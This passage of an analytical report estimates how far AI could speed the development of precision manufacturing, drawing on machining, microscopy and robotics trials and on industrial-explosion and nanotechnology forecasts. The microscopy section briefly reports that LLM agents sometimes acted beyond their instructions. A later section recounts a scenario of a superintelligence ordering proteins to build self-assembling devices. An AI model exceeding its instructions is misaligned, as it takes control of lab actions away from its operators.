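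Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, did better in a test that Andy, a mechanical engineer at the firm Amodo, describes in *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*. Andy gave the models engineering drawings of two parts to make on a lathe and scored each plan with 30 to 50 pass-or-fail checks. Every model identified that one of the available bars, though big enough to contain the part, left only 5 mm to hold it by. The models sometimes left out steps that they had handled correctly elsewhere, such as supporting the far end of the part. No model produced a fully working plan for the harder part, and asking the models to review their own plans did not raise their scores.

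One mistake usually ruins the part, so a plan has to pass nearly every check. If a model has a 95 per cent chance of passing each of 40 independent checks, its chance of passing them all is

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13 per cent.

At 99 per cent reliability per check, the chance of passing every check would be 67 per cent. A small gain in reliability could therefore turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. The calculation is simplified, because real mistakes are not independent and a forgotten support spoils every later cut.

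### Programs for machine tools

A computer-controlled milling machine follows a program that lists the tool's movements as coordinates. *MillBill* (2026) compares several ways of producing such programs for 100 parts from a public library of designs. Each system received an exact three-dimensional model of the part, so it had no drawing to interpret. A simulator then modelled the cutting and calculated how much of the finished surface was within 0.1 mm of the design.

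| Who or what produced the program | Surface within 0.1 mm of the design |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% |
| Geometry software following a standard plan, with no language model | 97.0% |
| The same software, with Qwen3.8-27B revising the plan | 97.4% |

Without the geometry software, the open model did worse than leaving the block uncut, which would have scored 10.6 per cent. Almost all of the accuracy came from the software, which calculated every coordinate while the model chose only the operations, tools and speeds.

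The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two larger models, which had a budget of $2 per part and no feedback from the simulator. When *MillBill* tightened the tolerance to 0.05 mm, GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher than the combined system, at 90.2 per cent against 89.3. The combined system took about 16 minutes per part, but no human programmer attempted the same parts, so the time saved is unknown.

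The simulation left out clamping, vibration, tool wear and tool bending. Gemini had got clamping and vibration wrong in Karvonen's test, so the high scores do not show that newer models have solved those problems. A tolerance of 0.1 mm is also 4,000 times coarser than the millionth of an inch required for a grating.

Even a correct program can crash the tool into a clamp if somebody has moved the clamp or changed the size of the blank. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026) therefore argues that separate software should check every program before it runs.

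Models also score well at computer-aided design, the step before machining. GPT-6 Astra reached 95.9 per cent on the BenchCAD benchmark, according to Atlas Cloud, a company that sells access to AI models. But a part with a good design file can still be very hard to clamp, cut or measure.

### Designing instruments

Gravitational-wave detectors are laser interferometers several kilometres long that sense changes in distance much smaller than an atomic nucleus. Mario Krenn and his colleagues used a computer to search for better designs in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023). They started from a large network of possible lasers, mirrors and light paths. An algorithm adjusted mirror reflectivity, mirror spacing and laser power together to reduce the calculated noise. The search produced more than 50 designs that outperformed a planned next-generation detector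 in simulation.

Nobody has built a full-size detector from any of these designs. Design takes up only a small part of such a project's time. Advanced LIGO, an upgrade of the existing American detectors, began construction in 2008 and made its first observations in 2015.

Engineers and physicists have built smaller devices designed by computers. In 2006 NASA flew a satellite antenna made of oddly bent wire, whose shape came from an algorithm that imitates evolution. Krenn's earlier program, Melvin, found new arrangements of crystals and mirrors for experiments with entangled photons, and physicists in Vienna built some of them on an optical table. In both cases, the parts could come from an ordinary workshop or a catalogue.

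These cases do not show whether an AI could design a working instrument when accurate parts are scarce. It could try by including the errors of the available parts in the simulation and searching for designs that tolerate them. This approach would be most useful to an AI without access to the best tools.

### Operating microscopes

Operating an atomic-force microscope takes constant small decisions about scanning speed, force and where to look. Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, connected language models to a real microscope and tested them on tasks from planning an experiment to analysing the results. The models, which included GPT-4o, struggled even to find information in the documentation, and sometimes acted beyond their instructions. The system could still calibrate the microscope automatically.

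By September 2026, AI agents could do more delicate work. A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp metal tip less than a nanometre above a surface and measures the tiny current between them. The image depends on the last few atoms of the tip. Operators reshape a bad tip by applying voltage pulses or pressing it gently into the surface. They then take another image to see whether the tip has improved, since the same action can help one time and do damage the next.

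*Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026) describes AI agents preparing tungsten tips for a scanning tunneling microscope at 4.5 kelvin. A person first taught the agents and initially approved every action. In two later runs, the agents received only a starting instruction and produced a usable tip without further help. In other cases, they failed to identify the underlying problem, and a person had to supply information or intervene physically.

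This trial involved the finest physical work described here, since success depended on the arrangement of atoms. The microscope provided the precision of movement, and the agents decided what to try next and when to stop. An AI with access to today's instruments could therefore do some atomic-scale work without precise hands of its own.

Tests of this kind may not predict how an agent will handle an unfamiliar job. Johnson and Abshire (2026), in *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, ran five language models in various arrangements through 53 microscopy tests and found that good scores did not reliably carry over to new tasks. This matters for making an instrument for the first time, because the work consists largely of new tasks.

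### Chip-making

Lithography is one of the few areas where time savings have been measured. Calculating how to distort a chip's mask patterns in advance can take tens of millions of processor-hours. In March 2024 Nvidia reported that running TSMC's calculations on graphics processors made them 45 to 60 times faster, and that a generative AI method that proposes a nearly finished mask then doubled that speed. Most of the gain therefore came from faster hardware rather than AI, and conventional software still calculated the final mask.

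AI can also reduce the number of experiments needed to develop a process. In 2023, Lam Research, an American maker of etching machines, reported in *Nature* on a contest between engineers and algorithms. Each had to find settings that would etch a hole of a given shape in a simulated machine, and each simulated experiment had a price. The algorithms rarely beat the best engineer on their own. The cheapest method, in which the engineer got close to the target and an algorithm finished, cost about half as much as the engineer working alone. The algorithms were much simpler than current language models and started with no information about etching, so a present-day AI might be able to do the whole task without the engineer.

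### Handling parts

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a new model for controlling robots (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). Humanoid robots running it sorted loose metal brackets into containers on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), one model kept track of the job while another moved the arms and hands.

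凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that the company did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long each took or how fast the line was moving. The number of attempts matters because a 96 per cent success rate could mean 24 successes out of 25 or 960 out of 1,000, and the smaller sample would be consistent with a true rate as low as 80 per cent.

智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that, on other tasks, the model's success rate rose from 0 to 93 per cent for closing a toolbox lid but only from 0 to 52 per cent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

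General-purpose language models can also control robots. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. Each model had five practice attempts per task and could keep its notes and code for the ten scored attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scored attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra fitted a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor every time. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

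In one test on a real two-armed robot, GPT-6 Astra chose and handled the right object in 90 per cent of attempts, compared with 30 per cent for conventional control software. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, reports that each attempt cost about $5 and that the setup had to compensate for the model's slow responses. Anthropic found that newer models improved most consistently when they could give a robot high-level commands, but seldom completed a whole handling task when they had to control its movements directly.

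None of these trials tests work at anything near micrometre accuracy. A bracket can land several millimetres from the middle of its container, an error thousands of times larger than a micrometre, and still count as a success. Some jobs do not need finer accuracy from the robot. A robot that loads a lathe only has to get the part into the chuck, which then holds it in the right place.

Scraping and lapping by hand require the worker to feel small errors. A fingertip can detect a step of a thousandth of an inch, or 25 µm, which would be invisible on ordinary video. The builders of ruling engines depended on such hand skills, and no trial described here tested them. An AI might not need these skills if it measured the surface with an instrument and removed material with a machine, as Zeiss does with its mirrors.

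### What the AI sped up

| Kind of work | Trial | Real equipment? | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Gravitational-wave detectors | No | None reported |
| Planning | Andy, *MillBill* | No | None reported |
| Planning | Nvidia's mask calculations | Yes | Twice as fast with AI |
| Control | Tip of a tunnelling microscope | Yes | None reported |
| Handling | Brackets at Mercedes-Benz | Yes | None reported |
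| Physical process | Lam Research's etching contest | No | Half the cost, through fewer experiments |

AI has been tested least on physical processes. None of these trials involved lapping a part or waiting for it to reach a steady temperature. There has been some work on coating. In 2020 a robotic laboratory at the University of British Columbia made, heated and measured thin films, while an algorithm chose the recipe for each new one. Like the algorithms in the etching contest, this one could reduce the number of attempts but did not make any single attempt faster.

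Faster design and planning save limited time if physical work takes most of the schedule. If a part needs one day of design, one of planning and eight of grinding and settling, an AI that did the design and planning instantly would cut the total time by only a fifth.

Some of the waiting follows from simple physics. A steel cube with sides of length *L* that is slightly too warm loses most of its extra heat in a time of about

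*τ* = *CL*/(6*h*),

where *C* is the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of steel by one degree (about 3.8 million joules) and *h* is the rate at which heat leaves the surface (about 10 watts per square metre per degree in still air). For a 10-centimetre cube, *τ* is about 1.8 hours. Going from one degree too warm to a hundredth of a degree takes 4.6 times as long, or about eight hours.

An AI could shorten this wait by running liquid over the cube, which raises *h*. It could also measure the part while it was still warm and calculate its size at 20 °C, if it knew the temperature throughout the steel. Engineers already use both methods, so an AI would save time only by applying them more widely or more accurately.

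## Arguments and forecasts about how much manufacturing AI would have to redevelop

People who write about future AI disagree over how much physical delays matter, such as the time a steel part takes to cool however fast an AI designed it. Some expect physical trials to limit the pace of progress no matter how intelligent the AI is. Others expect AI to multiply today's factories until trials become cheap, or to avoid machine tools by building with molecules. None of them counts manufacturing generations, so we have to derive the counts by applying their arguments to the cases.

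### Experiments that thinking cannot replace

The technology writer Kevin Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". In *Thinkism*, an essay on his website The Technium, he argues that finding out how something works takes a great many experiments, which take days, months or years however fast the experimenter thinks. Even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's, he writes, would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly expects AI to speed up discovery, perhaps significantly, but he denies that the results would arrive within the first year of a smarter-than-human AI. *The Thinkism Fallacy*, another essay on the site, adds that persistent researchers sometimes succeed where cleverer ones fail, because they keep repeating an experiment until it works.

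Several of the historical cases support Kelly. Guillaume could discover Invar's slow change in length only by remeasuring bars over many years, and the developers of EUV light sources learned what broke by running them. But the collider example doesn't hold in general. Someone who thinks of reversal can get better measurements from the tools already in the workshop. Watt, too, waited for a round cylinder until someone had an idea that any large ironworks could have carried out.

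Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish four stages: the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, their early adoption, and the later changes people make to use them well. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, and point to self-driving cars, which took decades. Rapidus, with working transistors but no working SRAM, is between invention and product. But much of the argument concerns how fast society takes up a technology, and an AI developing an instrument for its own use would need only one working example. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that superintelligent AI would bring much greater changes than "normal" suggests.

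*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, comes closest to addressing the problem of building a new machine. It argues that a very intelligent AI could learn from much less data than people need, but would still need some. The post acknowledges that an experienced engineer can design a complex circuit board that works the first time, but attributes this to manufacturers having already studied every chip thoroughly enough to predict its behaviour. Nobody has a comparable stock of well-understood parts for nanomachines.

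The same distinction applies to larger instruments. A microscope made entirely from catalogue parts might well work on the first attempt, but one that needs a better mirror than any yet made probably would not, because its maker cannot yet know how the last polishing steps will turn out.

The time one generation takes is roughly

*T* = *N* × *t*,

where *N* is the number of trials that must follow one another and *t* is the time each trial takes. If a mirror needs 20 rounds of polishing and testing at three months each, it takes five years. An AI that predicted the results well enough to need only four rounds would finish in a year. Even a perfect prediction would leave one round of three months, unless the AI also found a faster way to polish. Kelly and the LessWrong post both hold that *N* cannot fall to one for something really new, but neither estimates how far it could fall.

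### Factories that copy themselves

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) for Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI. It describes three stages, starting from existing industry. First, AI directs human workers, who wear phones with cameras and microphones so that it can advise them as they work. Next, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Finally, machines become small enough to copy themselves very quickly.

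For the first stage they multiply three rough gains. The best workers in a firm produce up to twice as much as the average, the best firms produce about three times as much, and people who lose office jobs to AI could double the manual workforce:

2 × 3 × 2 = 12,

which they report as about ten. This is a gain in output, and more output does not make a lathe more accurate. Better coaching might still help with the unwritten skills that Rapidus seems to lack.

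Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial speed of the robot stage in two ways. One method asks how long factories take to produce goods worth as much as their own buildings and equipment:

doubling time = value of physical capital / value added per year.

American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of capital, so at that rate it would take about two years to add as much value as its capital is worth. (The note prints billions, evidently by mistake.) Human labour accounts for roughly half the costs, but the authors expect factories that run day and night to more than make up for this. They also expect AI management to shorten the time by a factor of two to four, and settle on an estimate of a year or less.

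The other method asks how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as productively would do $240,000 worth of work. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in

100,000 / 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or five months.

But fast growth would also require new factories, which usually take one to two years to build, so the estimate rises to between one and two years. Replacing human engineers and managers with cheap AI then brings it back down to about a year. The paper gives this method less weight than the first, and at one point says only that the early doublings would probably take a few years.

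Growth would then speed up, because manufacturers get better at making things as they make more of them. From data on other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If the first doubling takes *T* years and the rate doubles after every *k* doublings, the total time is

*kT*(1 + ½ + ¼ + …) < 2*kT*.

With *T* at one year and *k* at three, robots would reach any speed the authors consider possible within six years. The authors don't give this total, but it follows from their assumptions. They suggest that the limit for machines is a doubling time of days or weeks, since fruit-fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

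### A more detailed model of growth

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar starting speed from much more detailed data. He uses government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and companion tables, which record each industry's buildings and equipment. Binder assumes that robots and computers replace all human workers, then calculates how fast the system could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

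In a simplified economy with one product, capital that produces a fraction *λ* of its own value each year, after repairs, doubles in (ln 2)/*λ* years. *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* extends this calculation to 398 industries and finds the mix of them that grows fastest. After allowing for costlier mining and construction delays, it estimates that *λ* is 0.59 to 0.95 a year, so the economy doubles every 9 to 14 months. This growth needs no new technology beyond the AI and robots.

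However, today's economy has the wrong mix for such growth. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects the first doubling to take several years, partly because the machine tools needed to build robots are scarce. *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* estimates that later doublings would take four to eight months, still using methods that people have used before. Some of these methods date from 1947, when factories used more labour and less machinery for the same output, and they would suit an economy in which robots made labour cheap.

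*The AI industrial explosion, part 4* gives the figure closest to precision manufacturing. It estimates that machine-tool makers could produce enough to replace all the capital behind their output, including their suppliers' share, in 0.079 years, or 29 days. But these would be copies of existing machine tools, so ten doublings would give an AI 1,024 times as many lathes, none more accurate than today's. The AI would still need reversal, finer measurement or a new process to build a more accurate one. The extra lathes would help indirectly, by letting it run many trials at once.

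The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not. To build a new instrument, however, an AI needs the research even to make one copy, and it can do without most of the growth.

Binder's argument is also conditional. According to the introduction to a Forethought podcast with him on the Effective Altruism Forum, his analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely one is.

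### What a dollar value leaves out

A doubling time based on the value of capital can hide a shortage of one cheap but essential part. Suppose a type of factory contains $99 of ordinary equipment for every $1 of special mirrors. The ordinary equipment doubles every year, and the mirrors double every four years. After four years the capital has grown from $100 to

99 × 16 + 1 × 2 = $1,586,

almost a sixteenfold increase. But there are mirrors for only twice as many factories.

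Davidson and Hadshar's first method would not reveal this shortage, because it adds all of manufacturing together. They acknowledge that some kind of equipment could hold back growth if it improves more slowly than robots and has no substitute. Binder's model would reveal the shortage if EUV mirrors had their own row in the tables, with their own delays, but they do not. The tables describe American industry in 2017, two years before chipmakers began volume production with EUV. The model also leaves out foreign trade, so it treats imported equipment, such as ASML's machines, as if American factories could make it.

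When a reader suggested that advanced chips might be the bottleneck, Binder doubted it, because chips make up a small part of the capital and a larger industry can compensate for long lead times. But he had not investigated in detail and said he might be missing a bottleneck within a larger sector. Another reader pointed out that EUV might be hard to expand quickly but that production of older types of chip would be much easier to expand. That is a good answer if the question is how fast the economy can grow, since the economy in Binder's model still doubles in just over two years even if robots and computing cost ten times his central estimate.

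An AI trying to build a machine better than ASML's would have to start with the scarce mirrors and the devices that test them. Zeiss took four years to open the first building of its current expansion, even with full order books as an incentive. Robots could work on such a building day and night, but they would also have to learn how to make the mirrors.

In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, the engineer Carl Feynman repeats an old observation that a machine shop can make any part of itself, given steel, a machinist and enough time, and proposes replacing the machinist with AI. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, by the nanotechnology researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, turns the observation into a test, which is to take apart every machine in the shop, list the parts, and check whether the shop can make each one. For precision work, the new parts must also be as accurate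 as the old ones. Otherwise, the shop could pass the test even if each generation of machines it made was slightly less accurate than the last.

Feynman estimated that a shop could copy itself in about five weeks, mainly by making everything five times smaller, since small machines generally work faster. But a part one-fifth the size needs one-fifth the tolerance to fit equally well. A 10 µm clearance becomes 2 µm, so the smaller shop needs more accurate tools from the start.

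### Building with molecules

The American engineer Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s that machines could build objects by placing molecules in exact positions. This would have a great advantage in accuracy over cutting metal, because all carbon atoms of the same isotope are identical and an atom in a crystal is either in its proper place or not. A machine that could detect and correct misplaced atoms could therefore make copies as good as the original, without needing a series of increasingly accurate lead screws.

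Living cells already build complicated machinery from molecules. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, has long argued that a superintelligent AI could begin with proteins and use them to build something stronger. Kelly's essay quotes an early version of this argument, in which the AI works out how artificial proteins fold in a few hours, emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and receives the proteins by courier two days later. Somebody mixes them, and they assemble themselves into a device that responds to sound and can build more advanced devices. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence could develop technology far beyond ours.

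Attempts to build with carbon have gone much more slowly. In the early 2000s Freitas and Merkle led the Nanofactory Collaboration, which aimed to sell desktop molecular factories by 2030. One of its first goals was a tool that would place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and release them. Releasing them is difficult because the atoms bond to the tool as well as to the surface. In an early simulation, a tool with a germanium tip left the atoms behind only once in five attempts, though it succeeded every time in a later simulation.

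Nobody could check which simulation was right. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, began experiments on diamond in 2008, and after ten months his group had only a few poor images of the surface. When the atoms at the end of the microscope's tip went out of place, the group had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. They switched to silicon, which is easier to prepare, and mechanically flipped pairs of atoms between two positions, but the project never placed carbon atoms on diamond.

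A computational physicist who reviewed this work in 2023 guessed that molecular factories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all. Supporters have often been too optimistic. For example, in 1999 Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010.

The strongest replies concern what AI would change. One is that 60 years of human research is a poor guide to what a million superintelligent AIs could do in a few years. The person who made this point put the chance of success at about 50 per cent but said this was a guess. Yudkowsky also no longer insists on diamond, so Moriarty's difficulties with that surface do not rule out other materials. AI agents prepared the tip of a tunnelling microscope in 2026, so one of those difficulties may already be smaller, although that work was done with tungsten rather than on diamond.

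Yudkowsky replied to *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* that sceptics had been wrong in the same way before. In 2008, he said, people told him that even a superintelligence would probably be unable to predict how proteins fold. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which is far short of a superintelligence, later predicted how a great many proteins fold. This is good evidence against saying that a problem is too complicated for AI, but weaker evidence that AI can do without experiments, because AlphaFold learned from a public collection of protein structures. Biologists had spent decades measuring those structures, mostly with X-rays, and nobody has a similar collection for the parts of carbon nanomachines.

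Simulation could supply some of the missing data, but accurate simulations of molecules are slow. With one of the most accurate standard methods, computing time rises with the seventh power of the system's size, so doubling the number of atoms makes the calculation take 128 times as long. A faster method, whose computing time rises with the cube, takes eight times as long, but it can misjudge the weak forces between molecules. Researchers use experiments to find out which errors matter. In *Radical Abundance*, Drexler similarly points out that nobody calculates the strength of a particular steel from the laws of physics, because engineers can look it up or pull a sample until it breaks. He does not conclude that design must wait for complete knowledge. Engineers built bridges long before they could calculate the stresses in them, and a cautious AI could likewise design with wide safety margins.

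A molecular factory would not solve every problem of precision. A metre-long silicon bar with every atom in place would lengthen by 2.6 µm if it warmed by one degree, so a large telescope or lithography machine would still need temperature control and a way to measure its shape.

### A proposal to do the missing analysis

Forecasters often examine only one input closely, cheap AI labour. In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho argue that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. Their example is a prediction by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that superhuman AIs would probably invent molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two.

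Denain and Ho propose defining one technology concretely, stating what the AI can do and what equipment it has, and then estimating how long development would take. They consider economic growth a poor substitute for this analysis, because an economy could grow a hundredfold without producing that technology. They accept fruit flies as proof that physical things can double quickly, but doubt that the comparison reveals much about machines.

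Denain and Ho also answer the objection that such forecasts never work. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years before they worked as he proposed. Denain and Ho admit that they chose these successes to make their case. Both forecasts also concerned whether something was possible. Tsiolkovsky's equation could be used to calculate the speed a rocket could reach, but not how many engines would explode during development.

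The only public analysis of this kind that Denain and Ho could name is Binder's design for a solar power system. The system uses thin plastic film panels meant to last one year, along with batteries and 1,000 km of power lines. Within about ten days, it could generate as much energy as was used to make it. If energy were the only limit, the system could double in about 16 days, even with factories and delays counted. Most of its mass is plastic, iron, steel and aluminium, and few of its parts need fine tolerances. Binder writes that robots and chips might slow growth more, but that their effect is harder to work out from first principles.

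An estimate of how much manufacturing an AI would have to redevelop for a new instrument could start with an error budget, which shows how accurate each part must be. The analyst could compare those requirements with what existing tools can make and measure, then estimate how many trials each gap would require and how long each trial would take. The total time would be the time needed to close the longest chain of dependent gaps. The number of trials an AI could avoid would be the hardest to estimate.

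### Generations and years under each view

The table applies the three main views to the three starting points. The inferred figures are rough, and most are based on how fast people have worked.

An AI with no industry would need six tenfold gains in precision, from 0.1 mm to 0.1 nm. These would take 12 years if each took two years, as Rowland's first engine did, or 126 years at the long-run pace. An AI with full access to today's tools would have one generation left to develop, and Hyper NA lithography is estimated to take ten years. An AI that had today's tools except the best ones would first have to recreate EUV lithography, which would take 12 to 14 years from a working prototype if the forecast for China is right.

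Binder's one-year doubling gives another estimate for an AI with no industry. Growing from a machine shop worth $1 million to America's $34 trillion of physical capital takes

log₂(34,000,000) ≈ 25 doublings,

or about 25 years. This is optimistic, because one shop cannot contain every industry that the calculation assumes.

| View | No industry | Today's industry, full access | Today's industry without its best tools |
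|---|---|---|---|
| Physical trials set the pace | 6 generations, 12–126 years (inferred) | 1 generation, about 10 years at human speed (inferred) | 2 generations, 22–24 years at human speed (inferred) |
| AI multiplies existing industry | 6 generations; about 25 years to regrow industry from one machine shop (inferred) | 1 generation (inferred); several years for output to double the first time (Binder) | 2 generations (inferred); no time given |
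| Molecules replace machine tools | No bypass until the AI has laboratories and computers (inferred) | No machine-tool generations, perhaps 2 molecular ones (inferred); days to the first device (scenario quoted by Kelly) | The same, if ordinary laboratories will fill its orders (inferred) |

Denain and Ho are not in the table because they offer a method but no estimate. The second row's entries measure growth in output, so they cannot replace the times in the first row. At most, they show how soon an AI would have more equipment for its trials.

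Much of the disagreement is about *N*, the number of successive trials. In the courier scenario, the proteins work almost at the first attempt, while Kelly expects many rounds of prototypes and failures. Better simulations would support a low *N*, but only for materials that researchers have measured well enough to check the simulations.

More factories reduce the delay only where trials can run side by side. Twenty workshops can test twenty polishing recipes in the time one workshop takes to test one, but a trial that depends on an earlier result has to wait for that result. Engineers running a thousand copies of a light source would find rare faults sooner than with one copy, but faults that appear only after a year of wear would still take about a year to find, unless the engineers could speed up the wear.

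The molecular view also assumes that a different physical process can supply the accuracy that machine tools now provide, as laser fringes did for gratings. But molecular tools, like those gratings, depend on existing industry, so an AI without that industry would probably have to cut metal first, even if it intended to build with molecules later.
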